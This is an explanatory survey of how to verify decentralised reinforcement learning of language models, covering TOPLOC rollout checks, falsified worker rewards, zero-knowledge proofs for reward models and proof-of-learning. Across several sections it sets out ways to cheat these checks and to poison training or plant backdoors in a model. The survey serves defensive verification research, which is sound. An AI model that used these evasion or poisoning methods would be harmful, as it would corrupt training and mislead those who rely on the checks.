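### How TOPLOC checks a rollout

A validator could generate each rollout again, but that would cost as much as the original work. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a cheaper check based on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It works as follows:

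1. The worker generates a rollout one token at a time. Before each token, the model computes a hidden state, a row of several thousand numbers that determines how probable every possible next token is.
2. For every 32 tokens, the worker's software picks out the largest of these numbers and encodes them in a commitment of 258 bytes.
3. The worker uploads the rollout together with its commitments.
4. A validator runs the finished text through the weights that the worker should have used.
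5. The validator compares its own numbers with the commitments and accepts them if they are close enough.

The fourth step is fast because the validator already has the whole text. Generating text takes a separate pass for each token, since each token depends on the ones before it, but the validator can process all the tokens in parallel. Prime Intellect says the check runs up to 100 times as fast as generation. Making the commitments slowed the workers by about 1%, and the commitments for a 10,000-token rollout take up about 80 kilobytes.

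The validator can't require an exact match, because different GPUs give slightly different results for the same calculation. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, each 4 is rounded away and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. With an ordinary hash, this small difference would make the validator reject honest work. TOPLOC instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs.

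The tolerance must be wide enough to accept results from honest machines and narrow enough to expose a different model. Ong and colleagues compared several types of GPU and several versions of the software for attention, one of a language model's main calculations. Their tests produced no false positives or false negatives. They discuss limits, including 8-bit arithmetic and model changes too small to exceed the tolerance.

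A larger run gives better evidence about false alarms. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (Prime Intellect, 2025) describes a run in which 1,253 GPUs generated four million samples for a dataset and a second version of TOPLOC checked the work. The company counted 37 wrongful penalties, a rate of 0.000925%. The median check took 25 times less computation than repeating the work, which is probably a better guide to ordinary savings than "up to 100 times". The company doesn't report how much cheating went undetected.

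### Text that the model never wrote

A valid commitment shows that a text went through the right model, but not that the model generated it. A worker could generate the answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large one only to compute the commitments. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the first version of TOPLOC could not detect this.

For INTELLECT-2, the validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. When a model samples its own text, most of the chosen tokens have a probability near 1. Text from a smaller model also contains a noticeable number of tokens to which the large model assigns a probability near 0, so the distribution has a second peak there. The technical report gives no error rate for this check.

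Other checks dealt with cheaper ways of cheating. Long rollouts cost more to generate, so a worker might stop early. Workers might also prefer easy tasks, or tasks they had already completed. To prevent that, the software chose each worker's tasks from a seed:

seed = worker's address × training step + number of files already submitted for that step

The validator could compute the same seed and confirm that the worker had attempted the right tasks.

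| Check | What the validator requires | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Commitments that match the current weights | Text from elsewhere that the worker ran through those weights |
| Token sampling | Token probabilities with no second peak near 0 | Text from elsewhere that the right model also finds likely |
| Termination | The maximum length, or an end marker with a probability above 0.1 | A rollout cut short where the model might well have stopped |
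| Task choice | The tasks that follow from the seed | The best of several attempts at those tasks |
| File format | A file that the trainer can load | False contents in a valid file |

The termination rule could also reject rollouts from honest workers, because a model that samples at random will occasionally draw an end marker that had a probability of only 5%.

These checks mostly concern whether the agreed model wrote the rollout. They give the trainer much less reason to believe the score.

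### Who computed the rewards?

In *INTELLECT-2*, workers sent the reward in the same file as the rollout. The launch post says that workers collect rollouts and "compute the corresponding rewards". The technical report confirms that they ran the model's code on their own machines, inside a sandbox. The sandbox protected the worker from the code, but the worker's owner could still change the result.

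The only check on rewards that the report describes is a bounds check, which required every reported reward and advantage to fall within a preset range. This would stop a worker from reporting a reward of 1,000. It would not stop one from changing a 0 to a 1, as the formula for the total reward shows:

R = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

The task reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term penalized the model for missing the token count stated in the prompt. A correct answer that missed its target by 500 tokens earned 0.85, and a wrong one earned −0.15. Both values occur in honest work, so a range check that accepts them also accepts a false report of 0.85 for the wrong answer.

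A false score could also make the trainer train on a group of answers it would otherwise have discarded. The INTELLECT-2 trainer discarded groups whose answers all had the same reward and collected more until it had a full batch. Ignoring the length penalty, it should have discarded a group of 16 wrong answers to one prompt. If the worker marked one as correct, the trainer would keep the group. Under the standard GRPO formula, the falsely marked answer would get an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 would get −0.26 each.

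It's possible that somebody recomputed the rewards later, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. Prime Intellect's trainer did recompute the probability that the model had assigned to each token in the rollouts, because the workers' software gave numerically unstable values. The technical report describes nothing similar for rewards. The documentation for Prime Intellect's *TopLoc Validator*, the program that accepted or rejected files, describes checking each file's hash but not recomputing its rewards.

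*Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl* (kevinbdsouza, 2025), a walk-through of the May 2025 training software made with the help of an AI model, gives a similar account. In it, workers score their own rollouts and write the rewards and advantages to files, and the trainer uses those values without returning to the original tasks. The walk-through is a weak source, since it mistakes TOPLOC for a reward based on answer length, but it agrees with Prime Intellect's launch post about where the rewards came from. Unless the validator's code contained an undocumented check, the trainer accepted any reward the workers reported within the range.

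That was probably due more to priorities than to the work involved. About 259,000 of the 285,000 tasks were in mathematics, where grading means comparing an answer with a reference. Programming tasks are harder to regrade because a trusted machine would have to run a stranger's code.

Even if every reward is correct, a worker can poison the training by submitting answers that deserve their reward but also contain something else that the model will learn to imitate. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested such attacks on GRPO training with several participants. When different participants contributed answers to the same prompt, the attack failed if very few of the answers were malicious, but when one participant supplied every answer to a prompt, the attack remained nearly as effective at low rates of malicious participation. INTELLECT-2 appears to have used the second, more vulnerable arrangement,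 since its workers reported advantages, which a worker can compute only if it has every answer to the prompt.

### Checking only some of the files

INTELLECT-2's validators checked random subsets of the submitted data, usually in about a minute. Collecting enough verified rollouts for a batch took 22 to 29 minutes from the start of each round, so the checks hardly delayed training. The technical report doesn't give the share of files they checked.

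Suppose they checked 10%, chosen at random, and that a check always exposed a false file. A single false file would escape 90% of the time. But a worker that submitted 20 of them would get all 20 through with a probability of only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. With 50 false files, the probability falls to 0.5%. The worker must not know in advance which files the validators will check, or it could do honest work on just those.

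A worker that failed a check was expelled from the pool and slashed, a blockchain term for taking away a participant's deposit or earnings. At a checking rate of 10%, someone who cheats on one file keeps the gain nine times out of ten, so cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than nine times the gain. Expulsion adds the loss of all future earnings, though it deters less if the owner can easily rejoin under a new address.

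Penalties work less well on someone who wants to damage the model and doesn't care about losing money. At the same 10% detection rate, they would get an average of nine false files accepted before the validators caught one, and the trainer might already have used those nine by then.

Random checking also can't catch anything that a full check would miss. If a check detects a false file only half the time, the chance that all 20 go undetected rises from 12% to 36%. If it never does, as seems to have been the case when a worker changed a 0 to a 1, all 20 will go undetected even if the validators check every file.

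### Fixing the random choices in advance

The second version of TOPLOC addressed text from elsewhere by making the worker's random choices reproducible. One way to pick a token at random is to add a separate random number to each candidate's score and take the highest total. If the worker and the validator draw these numbers from the same seed, the validator can tell which token the worker should have picked.

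Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the worker should choose the second token. *DiFR* (2025), which develops the same idea for checking any language model provider, measures how far the claimed token's total falls below the highest total. If the worker claims the first token, the shortfall is 0.3. Rounding on a different GPU can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals, so an occasional tiny shortfall is normal, but many large ones suggest that the tokens were chosen some other way. If the trainer sets the seed, the worker also has much less freedom to generate several rollouts and submit the best.

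The two machines have to use their random numbers in the same order, and whether they do depends on details of the software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running language models. If a filter leaves only one candidate for the next token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. A validator that does draw one will then use different random numbers for the tokens that follow, so honest tokens may look wrong. The more common program vLLM, which INTELLECT-2's workers used, doesn't have this problem. The paper also warns that the validator would have to reproduce the methods many systems use to speed up generation, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to approve.

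SYNTHETIC-2 also split large models across several machines, each computing a few layers and passing the result to the next. If the final output passed the check, the validators accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, they replayed the stages in order until they found the first faulty machine, and penalised only that one. This procedure saves effort, but SYNTHETIC-2 used it to produce a dataset, not to train a model as the results came in. The published descriptions of its checks cover text generation but not the rewards, which the finished dataset also includes.

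### Other distributed projects

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform that has used anonymous volunteers for reinforcement learning. The volunteers generate rollouts, validators check them, and a central trainer with a single GPU updates the model. The check resembles TOPLOC, but it records a 4-byte fingerprint for every token, based on the 32 largest components of the hidden state. This takes 128 bytes per 32 tokens, half of what TOPLOC needs. The check's tolerance adapts to differences in hardware, and volunteers don't have to disclose their hardware.

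Two 7-billion-parameter models gained about 50 percentage points each on tests of mathematics and programming after training on grail. The experiments measured how much data the machines had to exchange and how well the models learned, so they provide little evidence about resistance to cheating. Validators on grail also "assign performance-based rewards", but these appear to be payments to the volunteers. The description doesn't make clear which machine computes the scores used in training.

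INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2 relied on validators that everyone had to trust. *DICE* (2026), a design for adapting existing models on a decentralised network, replaces the single validator with committees whose members vote on disputed results. A poisoned result can get through only if enough members of a committee are malicious, which is less likely in larger committees. If a fifth of all potential members are malicious and a simple majority decides, a random committee of 5 has a malicious majority about 6% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 0.1% of the time. The drawback is that many machines repeat the same check. DICE's guarantee is a mathematical bound for suitably chosen committees, and it would cover rewards only if the members regraded the rollouts.

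Prime Intellect's software now makes regrading easier than it was in 2025. Its current documentation describes environments that separate the agent's work from the grading, traces that record the rewards, and a tool for scoring saved runs again. The company lists this tool under debugging, not security, but comparing new scores with recorded ones would expose a false reward wherever the grader gives the same result each time. The comparison would be less reliable where a language model does the grading, because two machines that run the grader correctly can give different scores.

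Prime Intellect also offers a hosted training service that doesn't use volunteers. As of October 2026, the company manages both the training machines and the generation of rollouts for customers of this service, according to the investment research site Sacra. These customers have to trust Prime Intellect, but they don't have to check the work of anonymous strangers.

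## Can a provider prove that a score came from the agreed reward model?

A customer who pays a company to run a reward model has to trust that the score came from the agreed model. TOPLOC doesn't help here because its validators need a copy of the weights, which a company that sells scores usually wants to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof could let the company show that it ran the agreed network without handing the network over. VRMaaS (verifiable reward-model-as-a-service), which Liao and colleagues built in 2026, applies this idea to reward models.

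The paper's example is a marketplace where workers submit answers, a provider scores them, and a third company pays the workers according to the scores. The provider, or someone who relays its scores, might swap in a cheaper or outdated model, use coarser arithmetic, return an old score for a new answer, move a genuine score to another request, or attach a valid proof to a different score from the one it covers. The design assumes that the provider may try all of these. But it relies on whoever registers the agreed model, because a provider that could register any model could register the cheaper one.

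### From a network to a list of small claims

To produce a score with a proof:

1. The model's publisher registers a commitment to the weights before any scoring starts.
2. The provider converts the weights and the input to whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.0372 becomes 37.
3. The provider runs the model on these whole numbers and records each operation, in a fixed order, as a task. Most tasks are matrix products, additions or table lookups.
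4. For each task, the provider proves that the output follows from the input. It also proves that the output of one task is the input of the next.
5. It proves that the weights in those tasks are the ones behind the registered commitment, a step called weight binding.
6. It packs the score and the proofs together with identifiers for the request, the model, the numerical settings and the checking program.

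The second step is necessary because these proofs establish exact equations and so, unlike TOPLOC, can't allow for rounding differences between chips. VRMaaS fixes every rounding rule in advance. All calculations then use remainders after division by a fixed prime of about 254 bits.

### Checking a matrix product at one random point

Matrix products make up most of a reward model's work. Suppose the provider claims that C = AB, where A has 2^d₀ rows and 2^d₁ columns, and B has 2^d₁ rows and 2^d₂ columns. (Zeros fill out matrices of other sizes.) Repeating the multiplication would be slow and would require the private matrices. Instead, the checker tests the identity

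C̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, k) × B̃(k, v), summed over all k in {0,1}^d₁

The tilde marks a matrix's multilinear extension, a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of a row number and a column number, each raised to at most the first power. When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals the entry in that row and column, but it can also be evaluated at any other numbers. Here u stands for the d₀ digits of a row number of A, v for the d₂ digits of a column number of B, and k for the d₁ digits that number both the columns of A and the rows of B.

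When u and v are row and column numbers, the identity is the rule for multiplying matrices. A correct product also satisfies it for every other u and v. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ at almost every point, so checking one random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

A small case shows how this works. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each matrix M has the extension

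M̃(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)M₀₀ + (1−x)yM₀₁ + x(1−y)M₁₀ + xyM₁₁

where M₀₁, for example, is the entry in the first row and second column. At u = 2 and v = 3, the left side of the identity is 100, and the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If the provider had changed the 22 in C to 23, the left side would be 97.

The checker can't compute the right side directly without A and B. The sumcheck protocol gets around this by having the provider send the expression inside the sum as a polynomial in k, which here is

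g(k) = 2k² + 18k + 40

The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random k, say 4, for which g(4) = 144. The provider must reveal Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16, with short proofs that these values agree with its commitments. Their product is 144, so the check passes. For larger matrices, k has more binary digits, and the protocol handles one digit per round. If A has 4,096 columns, the checker needs 12 rounds instead of adding up 4,096 products.

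### Tables for the nonlinear steps

Some parts of a network need operations other than addition and multiplication. The softmax in an attention layer uses exponentials and division, and normalization uses an inverse square root. For each of these functions, VRMaaS has a public table of allowed input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Other tables list permitted ranges, so that a number can't grow too large or leave an impossible rounding remainder.

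To prove that the private values s₁, …, s_D all come from a table t₁, …, t_N, the provider first commits to the values and to m_j, the number of times it used each entry t_j. The checker then supplies a random number β and tests

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the provider used 2, 2 and 5. The counts are 2, 1 and 0, and with β = 1 both sides equal 5/6. If the provider had used a 3, the left side would contain 1/(β + 3), and no counts could balance the equation except at a few unlucky values of β.

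Liao and colleagues put the chance that all these algebraic checks miss an error below 1 in 2²²⁰. The whole system is less secure than that, because it also depends on the hash function and the commitment scheme. The scheme's public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs about committed values.

### Attaching the proof to one request

Everything so far shows that a certain network turned some input into some score. The customer also needs to know that the network was the agreed one and the input was their own request. VRMaaS identifies each request by a hash of details including the requester's identity, hashes of the prompt and answer, and a nonce.

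This identifier affects the proof through the random numbers. In practice, the provider computes these numbers by hashing the proof so far, rather than waiting for a checker to send them. This standard technique is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hashed data includes the identifiers for the request, model, numerical settings and checking program. Changing any of them changes the random numbers, so the old proof no longer passes verification.

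The plain inference proof that stayed valid through six kinds of substitution left these details out. Liao and colleagues compared it with a reduced version of VRMaaS that kept them, making eight changes to valid records from a one-layer reward model and a two-layer transformer:

| Change to a valid record | Plain inference proof | Reduced VRMaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Altered proof | rejected | rejected |
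| Altered score | rejected | rejected |
| Different request identifier | accepted | rejected |
| Different model commitment | accepted | rejected |
| Different numerical settings | accepted | rejected |
| Different checking program | accepted | rejected |
| Different order of tasks | accepted | rejected |
| Old record reused for a new request | accepted | rejected |

The fourth row shows the cheap-model fraud. The plain proof showed that a network had produced the score, but the provider could still name a different network in the record. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that other proof systems could add the same details, so the test demonstrates the mistake but doesn't show that existing systems make it.

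They also tested the complete system on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It accepted an unaltered record at each size and rejected all 13 kinds of tampering. In four further tests, they changed the prompt's hash, the answer's hash, the nonce or the policy that governed the request, and the system rejected those changes too.

### Does the whole-number model give the same scores?

The proof covers the whole-number version of the reward model, so a customer needs to know how far that version departs from the original. Liao and colleagues compared the two on 200 pairs of answers for each model size and text length. Agreement means that both versions preferred the same answer:

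| Length in tokens | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98% | 99% | 97.5% |
| 256 | 97.5% | 98% | 97.5% |
| 512 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 93.5% | 95% | 94% |

Agreement fell as texts got longer, which is consistent with rounding errors building up. For the largest model at 1,024 tokens, the two versions disagreed on 12 pairs. In ten of these, the two answers had close scores. In one of the others, the original scored the answers 29.00 and 30.50, and the whole-number version scored them 37.82 and 35.62. The average error in a single score was 2.3 points, large enough that the paper's own acceptance rule would require finer arithmetic. The model's accuracy on benchmark labels also fell from 87% to 83% in this setting, though it rose slightly in some others.

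The proof can't reveal such errors, because the provider followed the agreed rounding rules exactly. Training texts can also be much longer than 1,024 tokens, and these tests don't measure agreement beyond that length.

### The price of one score

On one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, producing a score with its proof took 49.8 seconds for the smallest model on a 256-token text and 206.1 seconds for the largest on 512 tokens. Checking the proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Each production time is an average over one to five runs. The production times don't include the hardest case, the largest model at 1,024 tokens, for which weight binding alone took 198.3 seconds.

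Weight binding accounted for 59% to 77% of the total time in the four settings with complete timings. A provider must repeat this work for every request, because the points at which it must reveal values depend on random numbers that change each time. An earlier version of the software was far slower, taking 92 minutes for the largest model at 1,024 tokens.

One training step of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts. That run used graders, but if a reward model had scored the rollouts, one such machine would have needed about 57 hours to produce the proofs at 49.8 seconds each, or nearly ten days at 206.1 seconds each. INTELLECT-2 collected each batch in 22 to 29 minutes, so keeping pace would have taken roughly 120 to 155 machines even at 49.8 seconds per proof, which is the figure for texts of only 256 tokens. Checking the proofs would have taken one machine between two and six hours.

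Under Liao and colleagues' proposal, the provider can return a score immediately for provisional use and supply the proof before anything important, such as a payment, depends on it. This works less well for training, because a trainer uses the score within minutes.

### What the proof leaves out

The most serious gap for training is that VRMaaS proves only the computation that happens after the model has split the text into tokens and looked up a row of numbers for each one. The request identifier contains a hash of the answer, but nothing proves that the numbers entering the network came from that answer. A dishonest provider could feed in the numbers for a good answer, obtain a genuine high score, and report it for a bad one. The tests with altered hashes don't cover this case, because the hash here is correct. VRMaaS doesn't fully establish binding until its proof includes the token and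 lookup step.

The optional blockchain check is also partial. A contract (a program on the blockchain) can verify a 164-byte proof for about 217,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge for computation. But this proof covers only some consistency checks and the details supplied with it. The full verification happens off the blockchain, so a contract that paid out on this proof alone could pay for a score that nobody had fully checked.

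Privacy is another weak point. The blockchain proof is zero-knowledge, but anyone who checks the complete proof sees some values calculated from the weights, and each value reveals a little information about them. Hiding these values would require a different commitment scheme or another layer of proof.

Finally, VRMaaS will certify the scores of a badly trained reward model like any others.

### Faster proofs for ordinary language models

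Other researchers have worked on the same fraud for language models in general, where a provider secretly substitutes a smaller model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a zero-knowledge system that proved a run of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

Proofs for much larger models followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a given response. Its test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model.

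Solberg compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens. In the table, a picosecond is a trillionth of a second, and the VRMaaS figure comes from applying the same division to its largest complete test:

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRMaaS | 8 billion | 512 | 206.1 s | 50 | partly |
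| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 | yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | no |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion in use | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | yes |

The two slower systems ran on older GPUs, which explains part of the gap. VRMaaS also looks worse on short texts, because weight binding takes a lot of computation however little the model reads. Sable also gains speed by using remainders after division by a 31-bit prime instead of a 254-bit one, so each number fits in a single machine word. With a small prime, a wrong result may have the same remainder as the right one, as 12 and 5 do after division by 7. Solberg therefore had to prove that no step can produce numbers large enough for this to happen.

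FlashProve's batch averages 9.3 seconds per text. At that speed, one GPU would need about 11 hours for 4,096 texts of 1,024 tokens each. By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single output token. This is a limitation for a chatbot but might suit a reward model, which reads a finished text and gives one output. The tests Solberg describes for both systems used ordinary language models, so someone would still have to adapt the systems to scoring.

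Sable costs about 4.4 cents per 4,096-token text when it proves four at a time, or roughly $180 for 4,096 texts. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A service that scored 4,096 texts per update, with a separate proof for each score, would reach that number during the fifth update. For now, Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public. A customer could rerun such a model without any proof, but a Sable proof lets people check the result without the weights or a GPU. The proof for a single 4,096-token text is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

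### Proving the model that actually runs

VRMaaS, Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a whole-number copy of a model. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that commercial services run the floating-point original, and that the two can diverge on long texts. An honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof for the answer it gave. Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number model itself, with some loss of quality. On a standard text, the whole-number model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

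Song instead records the running model's intermediate results without changing the model. Afterwards, the provider proves only a random sample of the steps, each within a tolerance for rounding. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also use sampling to avoid a full proof, which they say takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Even with sampling, Song's prototype took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

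The saving weakens the guarantee. Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the looser setting still catches the usual frauds, because substituting a cheaper model makes nearly every step wrong.

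This reasoning applies better to a reward service that wants to save money than to one that wants to influence training. A service that ran the right model and falsified only the final score would alter a tiny fraction of the computation, so random samples would probably miss the change unless the checker always examined the last step.

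## Can a developer prove that training used the recorded data and rewards?

A developer could keep a perfect log of genuine rewards but train on different ones. Proving the claim about use therefore requires evidence that links the log to the finished weights. Researchers have tried two ways to provide this evidence. In one, a checker repeats parts of the training and compares the results. In the other, the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof that each update followed from its inputs. Nearly all of this work concerns training on fixed datasets, and the methods are much harder to apply to reinforcement learning.

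### Repeating part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a trainer keep a record of four things:

- the model's weights at regular intervals (checkpoints);
- which examples went into each update, and in what order;
- signatures of those examples;
- settings such as the learning rate.

To check a stretch of k steps, the checker loads the checkpoint W_t, trains on the recorded examples, and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, W′_{t+k}. It accepts the stretch if

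d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ

Here d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance that the checker sets beforehand.

Repeating every stretch would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues therefore had the checker repeat only the few stretches with the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged record to contain unusually large updates. If a pass has 390 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 10 steps, a checker that picks five stretches repeats 50 steps, or about 13% of the pass.

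The checker also has to know which weights training started from. Otherwise, someone who stole a finished model could train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point. The starting weights must either look random in a statistical test or come with their own proof. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained language model, so its record would need either a proof of the pretraining or a starting model that everyone accepts.

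### Why two honest runs disagree

As with the checks on rollouts from untrusted machines, the tolerance is necessary because different GPUs round differently. GPUs also differ in how they divide up the work and how long they wait for memory, either of which can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore the rounded total (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

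Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. One NVIDIA GPU, the A100, returned 0.0020, and another, the L40S, returned 0.

Each training step inherits the rounding errors of the previous one, so small differences can grow. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, settings and data order. They measured the gap between the two results as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was about 0.001 after repeating a single step and 0.955 after repeating the whole run, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

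Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the gap for the whole run to 0.569. But this slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and it didn't help with a larger classifier, ResNet-50. A checker therefore has to compare short stretches of training, before the errors build up.

### Forged records that passed

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) broke proof-of-learning by producing false records for two image classifiers with a small fraction of the compute needed to train them. The group included most of the team that had invented the method.

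One attack exploited the fixed tolerance. It passed even when the checker repeated every recorded step, and creating the false record required no training. A stricter tolerance would not reliably stop it, because the forger could adapt and the checker would start to reject honest records. The other attack exploited the rule for choosing which updates to repeat. The forger knew that the checker would pick the five largest updates in each pass, so the forger had to make only those five genuine.

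*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a valid log as a sequence of weights and data in which every step matches the update rule within a tolerance. A sequence can meet that condition even if nobody trained the model that way.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. To set the best tolerance, a checker would need an accurate model of the noise in training, which doesn't exist yet. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished weights can find a genuine training path to them that takes less computation. The researchers tried and failed. Independent training runs for ResNet-20 ended with weights about 71 units apart, while the weight vectors were about 55 units long, so training again is very unlikely to reach the same weights.

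### Making the repeat exact

If the checker could reproduce the weights exactly, comparing hashes would be enough, with no need for a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by having the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Most differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits, so the rounding removes them.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and checker's results match when they are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999, the checker gets 2.5001, and both round to a whole number, the trainer continues with 2 and the checker with 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the checker copies those choices.

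The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and for the language model GPT-2 (117 million). The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the checker's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Each step of GPT-2 training added about 20 megabytes to the log, or 200 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. The checker had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which roundings would matter.

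Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the checker each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

The checker still has to repeat the whole run and needs access to the weights and data. Srivastava and colleagues assume that at least one available checker is honest. They acknowledge that a trainer could manipulate the rounding log, but argue that this would let the trainer choose only between models that differ by a few roundings, which is far too little freedom to insert a particular backdoor. They leave a full analysis to future work.

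Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to several NVIDIA GPUs to work out the order in which each chip adds and how it rounds. One generation adds 16 products in two stages, for example, while the next adds them all at once. With these rules, an ordinary processor can reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplication exactly, as long as the checker knows which GPU the trainer used. The trainer doesn't have to change or log its calculations. Their program for doing this made no errors on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices.

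However, a training step includes many other operations. Badash and colleagues have not yet built their method into a complete model, and operations such as attention need further reverse engineering. Both teams also leave training across several machines to future work.

### Fixing the data order in advance

Proof-of-learning was meant to make forging a proof take at least as much computation as training the model. This might deter a thief who wants to claim somebody else's model, but not a developer who has already completed a training run and wants to conceal what went into it.

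Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A trainer should be unable to pass off one dataset as another, even with a large computing budget. The trainer gives a trusted checker its data, code and checkpoints. The checker must establish that the checkpoints came from training on that data, and that the trainer had no practical way to find a different dataset that leads to the same weights.

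For the second requirement, the data determines its own order. The trainer computes

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one character in one example gives a completely different order. A trainer therefore can't add or rearrange examples to steer the weights towards a chosen result, because each change reshuffles everything.

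The checker must then confirm that training followed that order. Repeating it would be expensive, so Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and held-out data is text the model hasn't trained on. Memorization of an example jumps just after the model trains on it, then gradually fades. If the trainer claims that the model trained on a text between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the jump should appear at the sixth.

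The same measurement can put an upper bound on how much data the trainer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out texts show a change in memorization below some threshold. If only 2% of the texts from one stretch of training fall below that threshold, then the trainer can have left out at most about 2/10, or a fifth, of that stretch's texts.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and also on public models with up to 1 billion parameters. Measuring 1% of the data in each stretch added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The test detected invented checkpoints and records that joined two different runs. The effect was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker towards the end of training.

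Secretly added data is harder to catch, because the checker can't test for texts it doesn't know about. Repeating a suspicious stretch of training revealed when 5% more data had been added from a different source. But a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues say they can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining with only about 250 documents.

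### Proving each update

A zero-knowledge proof of training could replace these statistical tests with a mathematical guarantee. The trainer commits to the data and weights, then proves that each update followed the agreed rule. If the proof system is sound, a cheating trainer has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, but the guarantee covers only what the statement includes.

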